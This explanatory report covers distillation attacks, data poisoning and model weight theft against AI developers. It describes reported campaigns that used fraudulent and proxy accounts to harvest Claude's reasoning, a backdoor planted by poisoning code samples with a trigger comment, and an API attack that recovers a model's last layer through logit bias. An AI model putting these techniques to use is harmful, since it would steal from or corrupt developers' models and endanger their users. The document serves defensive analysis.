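# Voluntary security practices for AI systems against distillation attacks, data poisoning and model weight theft

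## The three threats and what voluntary guidance is

AI model security is the branch of computer security that protects machine-learning models, and the data and machines behind them, from people who want to copy a model or change how it behaves. Developers of advanced models face three such threats. In a distillation attack, a rival trains its own model on the answers of someone else's. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. In model weight theft, an attacker steals the learned numbers that make up a finished model. Governments and standards bodies have responded mostly by publishing recommendations that developers do not have to follow.

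A company that builds a large language model first collects text, much of it from the public web and some from contractors. A training program then runs over this text for weeks or months on a large cluster of chips, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the text well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The company keeps the weights on its own or rented servers and sells access through an API (application programming interface), a connection over which a customer's software sends queries and receives answers. Customers never receive the weights. An outsider can attack the company through the data it collects, the weights it stores or the answers it sends out.

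### Distillation attacks

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Much distillation is ordinary engineering. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes in its issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* how companies use it to compress a big model into a small one that runs faster, costs less and fits on a customer's device.

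Distillation becomes an attack when someone does it without the model owner's permission (official texts also call this "adversarial distillation"). In the simplest version, the attacker opens accounts, sends prompts chosen to exercise a skill such as programming, saves the answers, and trains a second model, the student, on the pairs of prompts and answers. The attacker needs only a customer's access, usually under a disguised identity, and the computing power to train the student. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the student's quality depends partly on how many answers the attacker can collect.

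After a distillation attack, the owner still has its model but loses part of its lead, because a competitor has acquired some of the results of its research for the price of API calls. The attack also creates a safety risk, since the student may pick up the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. The owner can close the accounts but cannot recover the answers already sent, so the loss is permanent. It is also partial, because the student learns only from what the attacker thought to ask.

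Guidance on distillation is hard to write because legitimate and malicious uses look the same. The Forum's brief acknowledges that every method it lists has benign uses, which makes detection hard. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, distinguished the two by conduct. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that he defended legitimate distillation and condemned the "large-scale, covert industrial" sort. Scale and concealment are both matters of degree, so a developer that uses this distinction still has to decide how much traffic from one customer is too much.

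Usage of "model extraction" also varies. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) treats "distillation attack" and "model extraction attack" as synonyms. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard American reference on attacks against machine learning, uses "extraction" for attempts to learn a model's architecture and parameters by querying it. In this report, model extraction means any attack that recovers a model's behaviour or parameters through queries, including distillation attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* cites work showing that exact extraction is impossible and that even building a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive (NP-hard). Those results offer the company above little protection against distillation, because a distiller only needs a student that programs nearly as well.

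### Data poisoning

Vassilev and colleagues define a data poisoning attack as one in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. The attacker doesn't need an account with the company or access to its servers. If the company trains on text from the web, the attacker may only need to put text where the company's collection software will find it. A contractor who supplies data can insert or modify samples directly.

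Data poisoning can degrade a model's performance overall or make it fail on a few chosen inputs. It can also create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. For example, an attacker might plant thousands of code samples in which one odd comment line always precedes an insecure routine. A coding assistant that learns the association may write sound code until that comment appears in its input. To exploit the backdoor, the attacker must therefore influence both the training data and, later, what the finished model reads. Testers who do not know the trigger have little chance of finding it.

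Data poisoning corrupts a model without taking anything from the company. The owner can no longer rely on its own product, and customers may suffer before anyone notices. Of the three harms, this is the one an owner can in principle repair, by removing the bad samples and retraining or by going back to an earlier version. Somebody must first detect the fault, and the company needs provenance records, which show where its data came from and how it changed, to find the source. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016, was a simple case. Users corrupted it in less than a day, everyone could see the result, and Microsoft took it down. A hidden backdoor in a large model would be far worse, since the company may have to pay for much of the training again to repair it.

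Model poisoning is a related attack in which the adversary alters the weights themselves. The adversary needs access to the files or the training process, so the attack is more like a break-in than like planting text on the web.

### Theft of model weights

To steal weights outright, an attacker has to get into the company's internal systems by using an employee's stolen password, exploiting a software flaw, or recruiting someone who works there. The next step is exfiltration, the unauthorized copying of data out of those systems.

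Someone who steals a model's weights gets an exact copy of the model. The owner keeps its own copy but loses exclusive control, along with the safeguards that depend on running the service. It can't monitor the stolen copy for misuse, close the thief's account or change the stolen files, and the thief can retrain the copy to stop refusing dangerous requests. The theft can also make the version the owner still sells easier to attack, because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, an attacker who knows a model's weights and architecture can mount stronger attacks than one who sees only its answers. The difficulty of the theft depends on who attempts it, so the research organisation RAND grades protection for weights, from SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

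Vassilev and colleagues do not cover break-ins of this sort. They limit their taxonomy to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and leave attacks on the underlying platforms to traditional cybersecurity. That is a reasonable way for specialists to divide the work, but it means the company has to draw on two separate literatures, using the taxonomy for definitions of poisoning and extraction and cybersecurity guidance for protecting its platforms.

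| Threat | What the attacker needs | What the owner loses | Property breached | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation attack | A customer's access to the API, and computing power | Part of its technical lead; control over how others use the copied abilities | Confidentiality | No, but it can stop further copying |
| Data poisoning | Influence over some of the training data | Reliable behaviour of the model | Integrity, sometimes availability | Often, by retraining, if it detects the fault and can trace the data |
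| Weight theft | Entry to internal systems, or an insider | Exclusive control of the complete model | Confidentiality | No |

### Why one control seldom serves for all three

Security engineers classify harms by the property that an attack breaches. Confidentiality means that outsiders do not learn what the owner wants to keep secret, integrity means that nobody has tampered with the system, and availability means that it works when its users need it. Distillation and weight theft breach confidentiality, and poisoning breaches integrity. (Machine learning specialists tend to say "privacy" where other security engineers say "confidentiality".) A bill text of July 2026 in the U.S. Senate (2026) defines an AI security vulnerability as a weakness that could let a third party subvert any of these properties, and its examples include data poisoning and "model theft or extraction attacks". This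 broad definition is more useful for reporting flaws than for choosing defences.

Encrypting stored weights, for example, helps against theft because a thief who copies the files can't use them without the key. But the servers have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and customers must receive readable answers, which a distiller can still collect. Encryption doesn't help against poisoning either, because the bad data has already altered the model by the time there are finished weights to encrypt.

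Differential privacy is another, less obvious case. This mathematical method limits how much anyone can learn from a model about a single record in its training data. Vassilev and colleagues note that it gives no guarantee against model extraction, since it protects the training data and not the model. Query limits and checks for suspicious queries do address extraction, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around them. None of these measures would stop an employee from copying the weights to a drive and taking them.

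Some defenses help against more than one threat. Strict access controls on internal storage protect the weights from copying and the stored training data from alteration, and good logs help with almost any investigation. But a company could follow excellent advice on one threat and remain highly vulnerable to the other two.

The defences also differ in how far their security can be guaranteed. Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. No comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and according to Vassilev and colleagues, developers adopt many defences because they appear to work in practice. An auditor can check whether a company has encrypted its files with an approved method, but it is much harder to write a checkable requirement that a training set contain no poisoned data.

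### Who issues the texts

Four bodies appear repeatedly in this report. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the U.S. Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods, standards and guidelines. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the U.S. signals intelligence agency and also publishes security advice, often jointly with CISA. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) is a standards body whose members include companies, public authorities and research organisations.

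NIST's AI centre has changed its name twice. It began as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged that this left its main role more or less the same. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name matches the wording of a late September 2026 executive order that tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications. TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* explains that, for now, the order gives both phrases the same legal meaning. Documents from before the 2026 change use the name CAISI.

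NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties, which include developing security guidelines and best practices, helping industry write voluntary standards, and making voluntary testing agreements with developers. None of these duties gives it the power to compel a developer. In June 2026, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described the centre as a creation of the Commerce Secretary that a pending bill would write into statute.

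### From guidance to law

Guidance is the least binding kind of text. It consists of published recommendations that carry no legal penalty of their own, and both government agencies and industry groups issue it. NIST is unusually explicit about its status. A note in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues defines "guidance" as an informative reference for voluntary use, without the force of law. Joint advisories, such as the one on distillation that NSA, CISA and the FBI released in September 2026, are also guidance, although they look official.

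A code of practice is more organised. It sets out principles or provisions for a defined group of firms, which can publicly declare that they follow them. Governments and trade associations both write codes. The British government's code for the cyber security of AI is voluntary, but some codes elsewhere are backed by statute, so readers cannot tell from the title alone whether a firm may ignore the text.

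Members of standards bodies such as ETSI agree on technical standards, which are specifications written so that someone can check conformity with them. Using a standard is also normally voluntary. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, urged NIST and CAISI to develop such standards for detecting model extraction, limiting abusive API traffic and supporting forensic attribution.

Contract terms bind only the parties who accept them. The company above can forbid its customers from training competing models on its answers, and the Frontier Model Forum observes that adversarial distillation often breaks such terms. It can also require data suppliers to keep provenance records and employees to keep secrets. But someone who plants poisoned text on a public website has signed no contract with the company, and a distiller who registered under a false name may be impossible to find or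 sue.

Legislatures pass laws, and courts and regulators enforce them. Some laws punish attackers. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee recommended higher civil and criminal penalties after investigating distillation by Chinese firms, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI*. Other laws require developers to act. The bill that the Washington Examiner described would make them publish safety reports and submit to audits, with a civil penalty of $1 million per violation. Voluntary guidance addresses developers, so new penalties for attackers would not make it any more binding.

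An executive order can bind federal agencies without binding AI developers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the AI security order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 encourages developers to give the government early access to new models but does not require it, and expressly disclaims any licensing regime. Another firm, Wilson Sonsini, notes that the order directs CISA to issue Binding Operational Directives, which are compulsory instructions to agencies, for the defence of civilian federal systems. CISA can only advise the companies that sell models to those agencies.

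Voluntary guidance can become compulsory for particular firms, most clearly through government purchasing. NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, reaches federal contractors through procurement rules and through FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* predicts that NIST's 2026 draft on AI data centres, voluntary for private firms as written, may become compulsory in the same way. These purchasing rules already exist, whereas a second route, through litigation, is a forecast by lawyers. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a legal commentary of January 2026, predicts that another nonbinding NIST draft could become a benchmark by which regulators and plaintiffs judge whether a company took reasonable care. A developer could then be faulted for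 ignoring NIST guidance without gaining a legal defence by following it, because NIST's disclaimer in the taxonomy states that the document creates neither a legal requirement nor a legal defence.

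## Reports of distillation campaigns against deployed models

Most public evidence about distillation attacks comes from the companies whose models the attackers queried. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each described such attempts in February 2026. In September, three American security agencies issued a joint advisory that accused six Chinese companies of distillation attacks and recommended countermeasures to developers. The case for those countermeasures depends largely on how reliable the reports are.

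### Anthropic's disclosure of February 2026

Anthropic gave the fullest of the three company reports. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said this violated its terms of service and its regional restrictions, under which it doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

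MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000, less than 1% of the total. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted coding and "agentic" skills, meaning the ability to carry out a task in many steps using other software. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed. Developers value such chains of thought as training data because a student model can learn from them how to work towards an answer. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric. Such grades can serve as the reward signal in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error. DeepSeek also asked for censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, and Anthropic thinks it wanted these to train its own models to steer conversations away from forbidden topics.

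Anthropic discovered the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Many ordinary customers also switch on the day a new model appears, so the switch alone proves little. Anthropic has stronger evidence in the timing of the traffic, which matched MiniMax's public product roadmap.

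The campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, with 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but a programmer who uses Claude all day could plausibly reach 670 exchanges within a few weeks. A per-account limit that allowed for such use would not stop the average account in the campaigns. A limit of 100 exchanges would force the attackers to use 160,000 accounts to collect the same data, but it would also cut off many honest customers. A more generous limit might still have caught some of Moonshot's accounts. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of them, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

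The campaigns were much easier to see in aggregate. A typical prompt, according to Anthropic, asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. This would not look suspicious from one customer, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and synchronised their traffic.

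Many of the accounts belonged to commercial proxy services, which resell access to American models. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. This mixing makes a campaign harder to detect and its requests harder to count. Anthropic doesn't explain how it separated distillation requests from the others.

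Anthropic responded by building classifiers to detect distillation patterns, including attempts to extract chains of thought, and tools to detect coordinated activity across many accounts. It tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes attackers had used most often to open fraudulent accounts. It also shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. It is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training a rival model without making them worse for customers.

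### OpenAI's memo and Google's report

OpenAI had made its accusation eleven days earlier, in a memo to the U.S. House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Arámburo, who saw the memo, wrote that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. OpenAI also warned that the loss of safeguards in copied models could make misuse in biology or chemistry easier, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). The committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, said that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek", according to the report carried by NDTV.

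On the same day as OpenAI's memo, Google Threat Intelligence Group published the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which described frequent extraction attempts by private companies and researchers all over the world. It named none of them and didn't single out China. It also said that during 2025 Google saw no direct attacks on frontier models from the government-backed hacking groups it tracks. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's account, since DeepSeek and the others are companies, but Google's findings suggest that the practice extends well beyond a few Chinese laboratories.

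Google describes only one campaign in detail, in which an attacker sent more than 100,000 prompts. Google normally shows customers a summary of its Gemini models' internal reasoning, and the attacker tried to make Gemini reveal the full version. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that the attacker wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and "lowered the risk", which may not mean that they stopped it completely. It adds that some of its defences can degrade the performance of a student model trained on Gemini's answers.

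Google also says that extraction doesn't threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of AI services, and so rarely puts ordinary users at risk. This claim covers customers' data, not the developer's own secrets.

### Anthropic's letter about Alibaba

Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter of 10 June 2026 to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee. It wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The operators targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

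By the dates in the letter, the campaign lasted 45 days, which works out to about 640,000 exchanges a day. Each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges in all, or 26 a day if every account was active throughout. That rate is ordinary for someone who programs with an AI assistant, though the true rate per active account was higher if Anthropic closed some accounts and the operators opened replacements.

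The Alibaba campaign was nearly twice as large as the three earlier campaigns combined, and it began two months after Anthropic announced its stronger defences. Those defences evidently didn't stop it from collecting a great deal of data, but they may have helped Anthropic notice a campaign it would previously have missed. Distillation may therefore not have grown as fast as the reported numbers.

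### The joint advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI released cybersecurity advisory AA26-251A (WaterISAC, *Joint Advisory*, 2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". The agencies object to the scale of the distillation, the disguised access and the breach of providers' terms, not to distillation itself.

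The agencies gave unusual detail about each company. The table below draws on accounts from CyberScoop, SecureWorld (*U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026) and The Next Web (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

| Company | American models it queried | What it wanted, according to the agencies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Four versions of Claude, Gemini 2.5 previews, several GPT-4 variants, GPT-5, Grok 4 | Training data for R1 and V3, including written-out reasoning, legal work and agentic tasks |
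| Moonshot AI | 18 models, among them Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Coding, mathematics, vision and agentic reasoning for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Customer service and agentic work for its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet and Opus, Gemini | Reasoning and reinforcement learning data for its M2 model |
| StepFun | Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, several GPT-5 variants | Coding and agentic functions for its Step 4 model |
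| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Chain-of-thought reasoning |

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and GPT-5 and Grok 4 came out that summer, so they can have contributed only to later versions of R1 or to later models. The Next Web dates the Alibaba activity in the advisory to late 2025, months before the campaign described in Anthropic's letter. The advisory therefore adds a second accusation against Alibaba and doesn't confirm the one in the letter.

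The agencies also said that the figure that made DeepSeek famous, V3's reported training cost of $5.6 million, is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation. SecureWorld regards this as advocacy, since the agencies drew on DeepSeek's own technical report and offered no independent accounting.

According to the agencies, the companies gained access through fraudulent accounts, single accounts used from many addresses, and pools of premium subscriptions shared among staff. They also sent requests through cloud providers and through third-party aggregators, which combine access to many models and can remove data that identifies the customer. Other access came from grey-market resellers, known as transfer stations, which offer American models at a fraction of the official price and bypass both Chinese and American restrictions. Central routing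 software connected these channels and moved traffic to another when a provider blocked one. As a result, a single provider may see only a small part of a campaign, while an aggregator outside its control holds the information that would identify the customer.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, covers most of this behaviour. The agencies added four practices that it didn't cover: evading regional and subscription limits, routing requests centrally, removing metadata automatically and choosing channels by price. SecureWorld takes the use of ATLAS as a sign that the government wants companies to treat distillation as hostile activity that happens in stages, like a network intrusion, rather than as a commercial dispute.

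The warning signs in the advisory resemble those that Anthropic published. They include new accounts that reach their maximum usage at once, when most customers build up gradually, and usage out of proportion to the subscription. Others are similar registration and payment details across accounts, frequent switches between models, and activity that coincides across a pool of accounts. Query volumes on a single topic ranged from thousands to millions, which the agencies considered "far exceeding legitimate use". Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A company that buys accounts for its staff will pay for them all in the same way, and a firm that compares AI models will switch between them frequently.

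### What the agencies recommend

The advisory's main recommendations are to detect campaigns by their patterns of use, alter the answers that suspected distillers receive, and share information across the industry.

Detection is the least controversial practice. It builds on methods that online services already use against fraud, and the agencies add standard ATLAS measures such as rate limits, access controls and red-teaming (hiring people to attack one's own system). Providers have good reason to correlate accounts, because a rule that checks each account separately would have missed much of the traffic Anthropic describes.

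Altering answers is more contentious. The agencies suggest that a provider could give suspected distillers shallower reasoning, a different but still correct line of reasoning, or variations in style. They say the provider shouldn't tell the distillers, who could then switch to another account, but should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators. Google had already said in February that it used defences of this kind, and Anthropic had said that it was developing them. The next section describes experiments on how much these alterations harm a student model.

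The Next Web objects that the government is advising companies to quietly degrade service for customers against whom they have proved nothing. The size of this problem depends on how rare distillers are. If a provider had 10 million accounts, 25,000 of them belonging to distillers, a detector that caught 90% of the distillers and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 22,500 distillers and nearly 100,000 honest customers. More than four in five of the people receiving altered answers would be innocent. Real detectors may do much better, particularly if they judge whole clusters of accounts, but none of the reports gives an error rate. Honest customers would also have no way to discover the mistake and complain. A different but correct line of reasoning would do them little harm, but shallower reasoning could spoil their work, so it would make sense for a provider to reserve the harsher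 alterations for cases where it has the strongest evidence.

Another drawback, according to SecureWorld, is that any heavy user who gets a poor answer may wonder whether the provider has secretly downgraded their account, now that the agencies have published the recommendation.

The agencies recommend sharing information because campaigns spread across providers, cloud platforms and aggregators. If one company identifies a proxy network, the others can check whether the same network is querying their models. Anthropic says industry partners helped confirm some of its attributions in this way. But as SecureWorld points out, the agencies don't say who should convene the exchange or what legal protection the participants would have. These omissions could easily prevent the exchange, because the agencies are asking direct competitors to share data about customers.

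### Denials and silence

Chinese officials reject the accusations. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the September advisory a deliberate attack on China's development in AI, according to The Next Web. PC Gamer reported that the embassy had already dismissed the White House's April memorandum on distillation as "pure slander". As reported, neither statement addresses specific accounts or dates.

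None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, and Alibaba didn't immediately reply to questions about Anthropic's letter in June. Their silence shouldn't count as an admission, because a company may have legal reasons not to comment and would find it hard to rebut evidence that Anthropic and the agencies have largely not made public.

### How much the reports establish

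The developers have an interest in how the government responds to their accusations. Anthropic used its February disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips. It said that large-scale distillation needs such chips, so Chinese progress doesn't show that the controls are useless. Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in Fortune that in June Anthropic was asking the government for protection that existing export controls don't provide. OpenAI wrote to a committee that was already concerned about Chinese competition. The developers' interest doesn't make the accusations false, and only they have the server logs, but it is a reason to want outside confirmation.

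Outsiders can't currently check the attribution because Anthropic hasn't published the underlying data. It would have good reasons not to, since publication could expose customers and show attackers which traces to remove. Anthropic says it identified each company "with high confidence" from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure indicators. It also says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched data from the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. If accurate, these links are strong evidence, much stronger than the fact that some traffic came from China.

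The advisory provides some of the missing confirmation, but less than readers might expect from a document issued by three agencies. Several of its details had already appeared in Anthropic's disclosure, including MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and the prompts that asked for the reasoning behind a completed answer. The agencies also cite industry disclosures about proxy networks with tens of thousands of accounts. On these points the advisory may only repeat what Anthropic reported. The material on StepFun and Z.AI goes beyond Anthropic's disclosure, and the agencies may have used their own intelligence for it. However, readers can't tell which claims the agencies verified independently.

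The role of the Chinese government is even less certain. The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that they inferred this awareness and presented no direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop described the practice as tacitly encouraged by leaders in Beijing, which is a stronger claim than the agencies' statement supports.

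The reports give the least information about how much the Chinese companies gained. Exchanges, prompts and tokens measure how much a company collected, and these units aren't comparable with one another, since one exchange may contain ten words or ten thousand. The data also varies widely in usefulness. DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest of the three in Anthropic's disclosure, but it used prompts to elicit written-out reasoning, perhaps the most valuable material. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges may have included many near-duplicates. Measuring the gain would require training the same student model with and without the stolen answers and comparing the results, which only the accused companies could do for their own models.

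The evidence is therefore considerably better for illegitimate access than for a large transfer of capability. This may be enough for voluntary guidance, since providers have reason to look for networks of fraudulent accounts whatever their owners do with the answers. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, likewise urges policymakers to focus on illegitimate access. In *The distillation panic*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert proposes calling this conduct "jailbreaking or abuse" instead of "distillation". A proposal published by Just Security calls for export restrictions and financial sanctions against the companies responsible, on the grounds that private technical defences have proved insufficient. Because such measures would punish particular companies, a government imposing them would need to show much more of its evidence than the agencies have so far.

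## Experiments on distillation and the defences against it

Outsiders have to judge distillation from experiments with smaller models, in which researchers distil a teacher model into a student model, add a defence and see what changes. In these experiments, the student gains real ability from the teacher's ordinary text answers. Most attempts to prevent this by changing the answers either have little effect on the student or make the service noticeably worse for honest customers.

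### How a student learns from a teacher

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name. It starts from the observation that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers carry information. An image classifier that sees a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but it will give "carrot" a far smaller one. A student model that learns only the correct label, "car", doesn't learn this difference.

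The classifier computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. It divides each score by a number T, called the temperature, raises e to the power of the result, and scales the results so that they add up to one. T is normally 1. If the scores are 10 for "car", 5 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot", the probabilities at T = 1 are 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%, so the student can learn little from the difference between the two wrong labels. At T = 5 the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, which makes the difference much easier to learn from.

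*On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) gives the student's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, as a weighted sum of two terms. With the scaling that Hinton and colleagues recommend, it is:

L = w · H(y, q(1)) + (1 − w) · T² · KL(p(T) ‖ q(T))

The first term, the cross-entropy between the true label y and the student's ordinary probabilities q(1), equals minus the logarithm of the probability the student gives the correct label. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities q(T) are from the teacher's p(T) at the raised temperature, and is zero when they match. The weight w sets the balance between the two terms, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a low weight on the true labels. Raising the temperature shrinks the second term's influence on training by a factor of about T², so they multiply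 that term by T² to compensate.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test on handwritten digits in which a small network made 146 errors when it trained alone and 74 when it also learned to match a large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. The large network made 67. In another version, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they adjusted one number in the small network, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

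At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, but a distiller who buys API access usually receives only the token the model draws. The student therefore trains on finished text, and its loss is the average of −log q(answer) over the answers collected, where q(answer) is the probability that the student would produce that answer.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) proved in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that, at a temperature of 1, this simpler loss pushes the student in the same direction on average as the full divergence. The push is noisier because each answer is one random draw from the teacher's probabilities. Withholding the probabilities therefore makes distillation less efficient but does not block it.

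### How much ability transfers

The first well-known attempts to imitate commercial chatbots date from 2023. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) reviews these attempts, including Stanford's Alpaca, trained on 52,000 instructions and answers generated by GPT-3.5, and Vicuna, trained on about 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers claimed "90% of ChatGPT quality", but quality in conversation is hard to measure. Recent experiments mostly use mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

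Javaheri and colleagues compared distillation with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. They also tried the two in sequence, as a serious competitor probably would. The teacher was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters (14B), except for the smallest student, which had a 1.5B teacher. The scores below are average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Student | Before training | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
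|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.0% | 80.1% | 82.2% | – |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1% | 36.6% | 64.7% | – |

Distillation alone improved every student by 3 to 27 points. The student's size doesn't explain this spread, and its model family seems to matter more.

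The last two columns are more useful for judging an attack. A company with the resources to distil Claude would do its own reinforcement learning anyway, so its gain from the teacher's answers is the difference between those columns. That difference is about one point or less for the Qwen students, which may be due to chance, but more than six points for Gemma and the smaller Llama. The accused companies' gains could similarly have ranged from negligible to substantial, depending on what their models could already do.

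Distillation helps later training because it widens the range of problems a student model can solve. Javaheri and colleagues measured this with pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. Distillation raised pass@k for large k more than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning works by rewarding successes, so the student must sometimes succeed. A student that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts is of little practical use, but reinforcement learning can make that success common.

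More data from the teacher didn't always help. Collecting three or eight answers to each question instead of one made the smallest student slightly worse, while harder questions improved it by up to two points. When a newer model, Qwen3 14B, replaced the 7B student's teacher, the student's score fell to 54.4%, well below its score before training. This may be because newer reasoning models write long responses and the test cut every response off at 2,048 tokens.

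The Llama 3B student learned from about 8,000 answers. DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest that Anthropic reported, collected nearly twenty times as many exchanges. But a large model already good at mathematics has less to learn from each answer, and Javaheri and colleagues lacked the resources to run the full sequence on any model larger than 3B. Their results are good evidence that the method works, but give little indication of how much it would improve a frontier model.

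### Recovering parameters through an API

Distillation copies a model's behaviour, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that queries can also reveal some of a commercial model's weights.

Their attack uses the shape of the model's last layer. Just before choosing a token, the model computes a list of h numbers, where h is at most a few thousand in the models whose sizes they published. It multiplies this list by a matrix W to get one score for each token in a vocabulary that may contain 100,000. The full list of scores for any prompt therefore depends on only h numbers. Once an attacker has collected enough of these score lists, each new one is a combination of earlier ones, and the attacker can find h from the point where this starts. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then recovers W itself, up to an unknown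 transformation.

No commercial API that the researchers knew of returned the full list of scores. Some returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a "logit bias" to make chosen tokens more or less likely. Together, these two features were enough to reconstruct the full list.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two small models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12 respectively. They also found the hidden dimension, h, of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting that model's full last layer would cost between $2,000 and $8,000, depending on the version, but did not extract it.

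The attack did little practical damage. It reaches only one layer of the model, and the researchers saw no obvious way to extend it to others. But it showed that convenient API features can leak secrets, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

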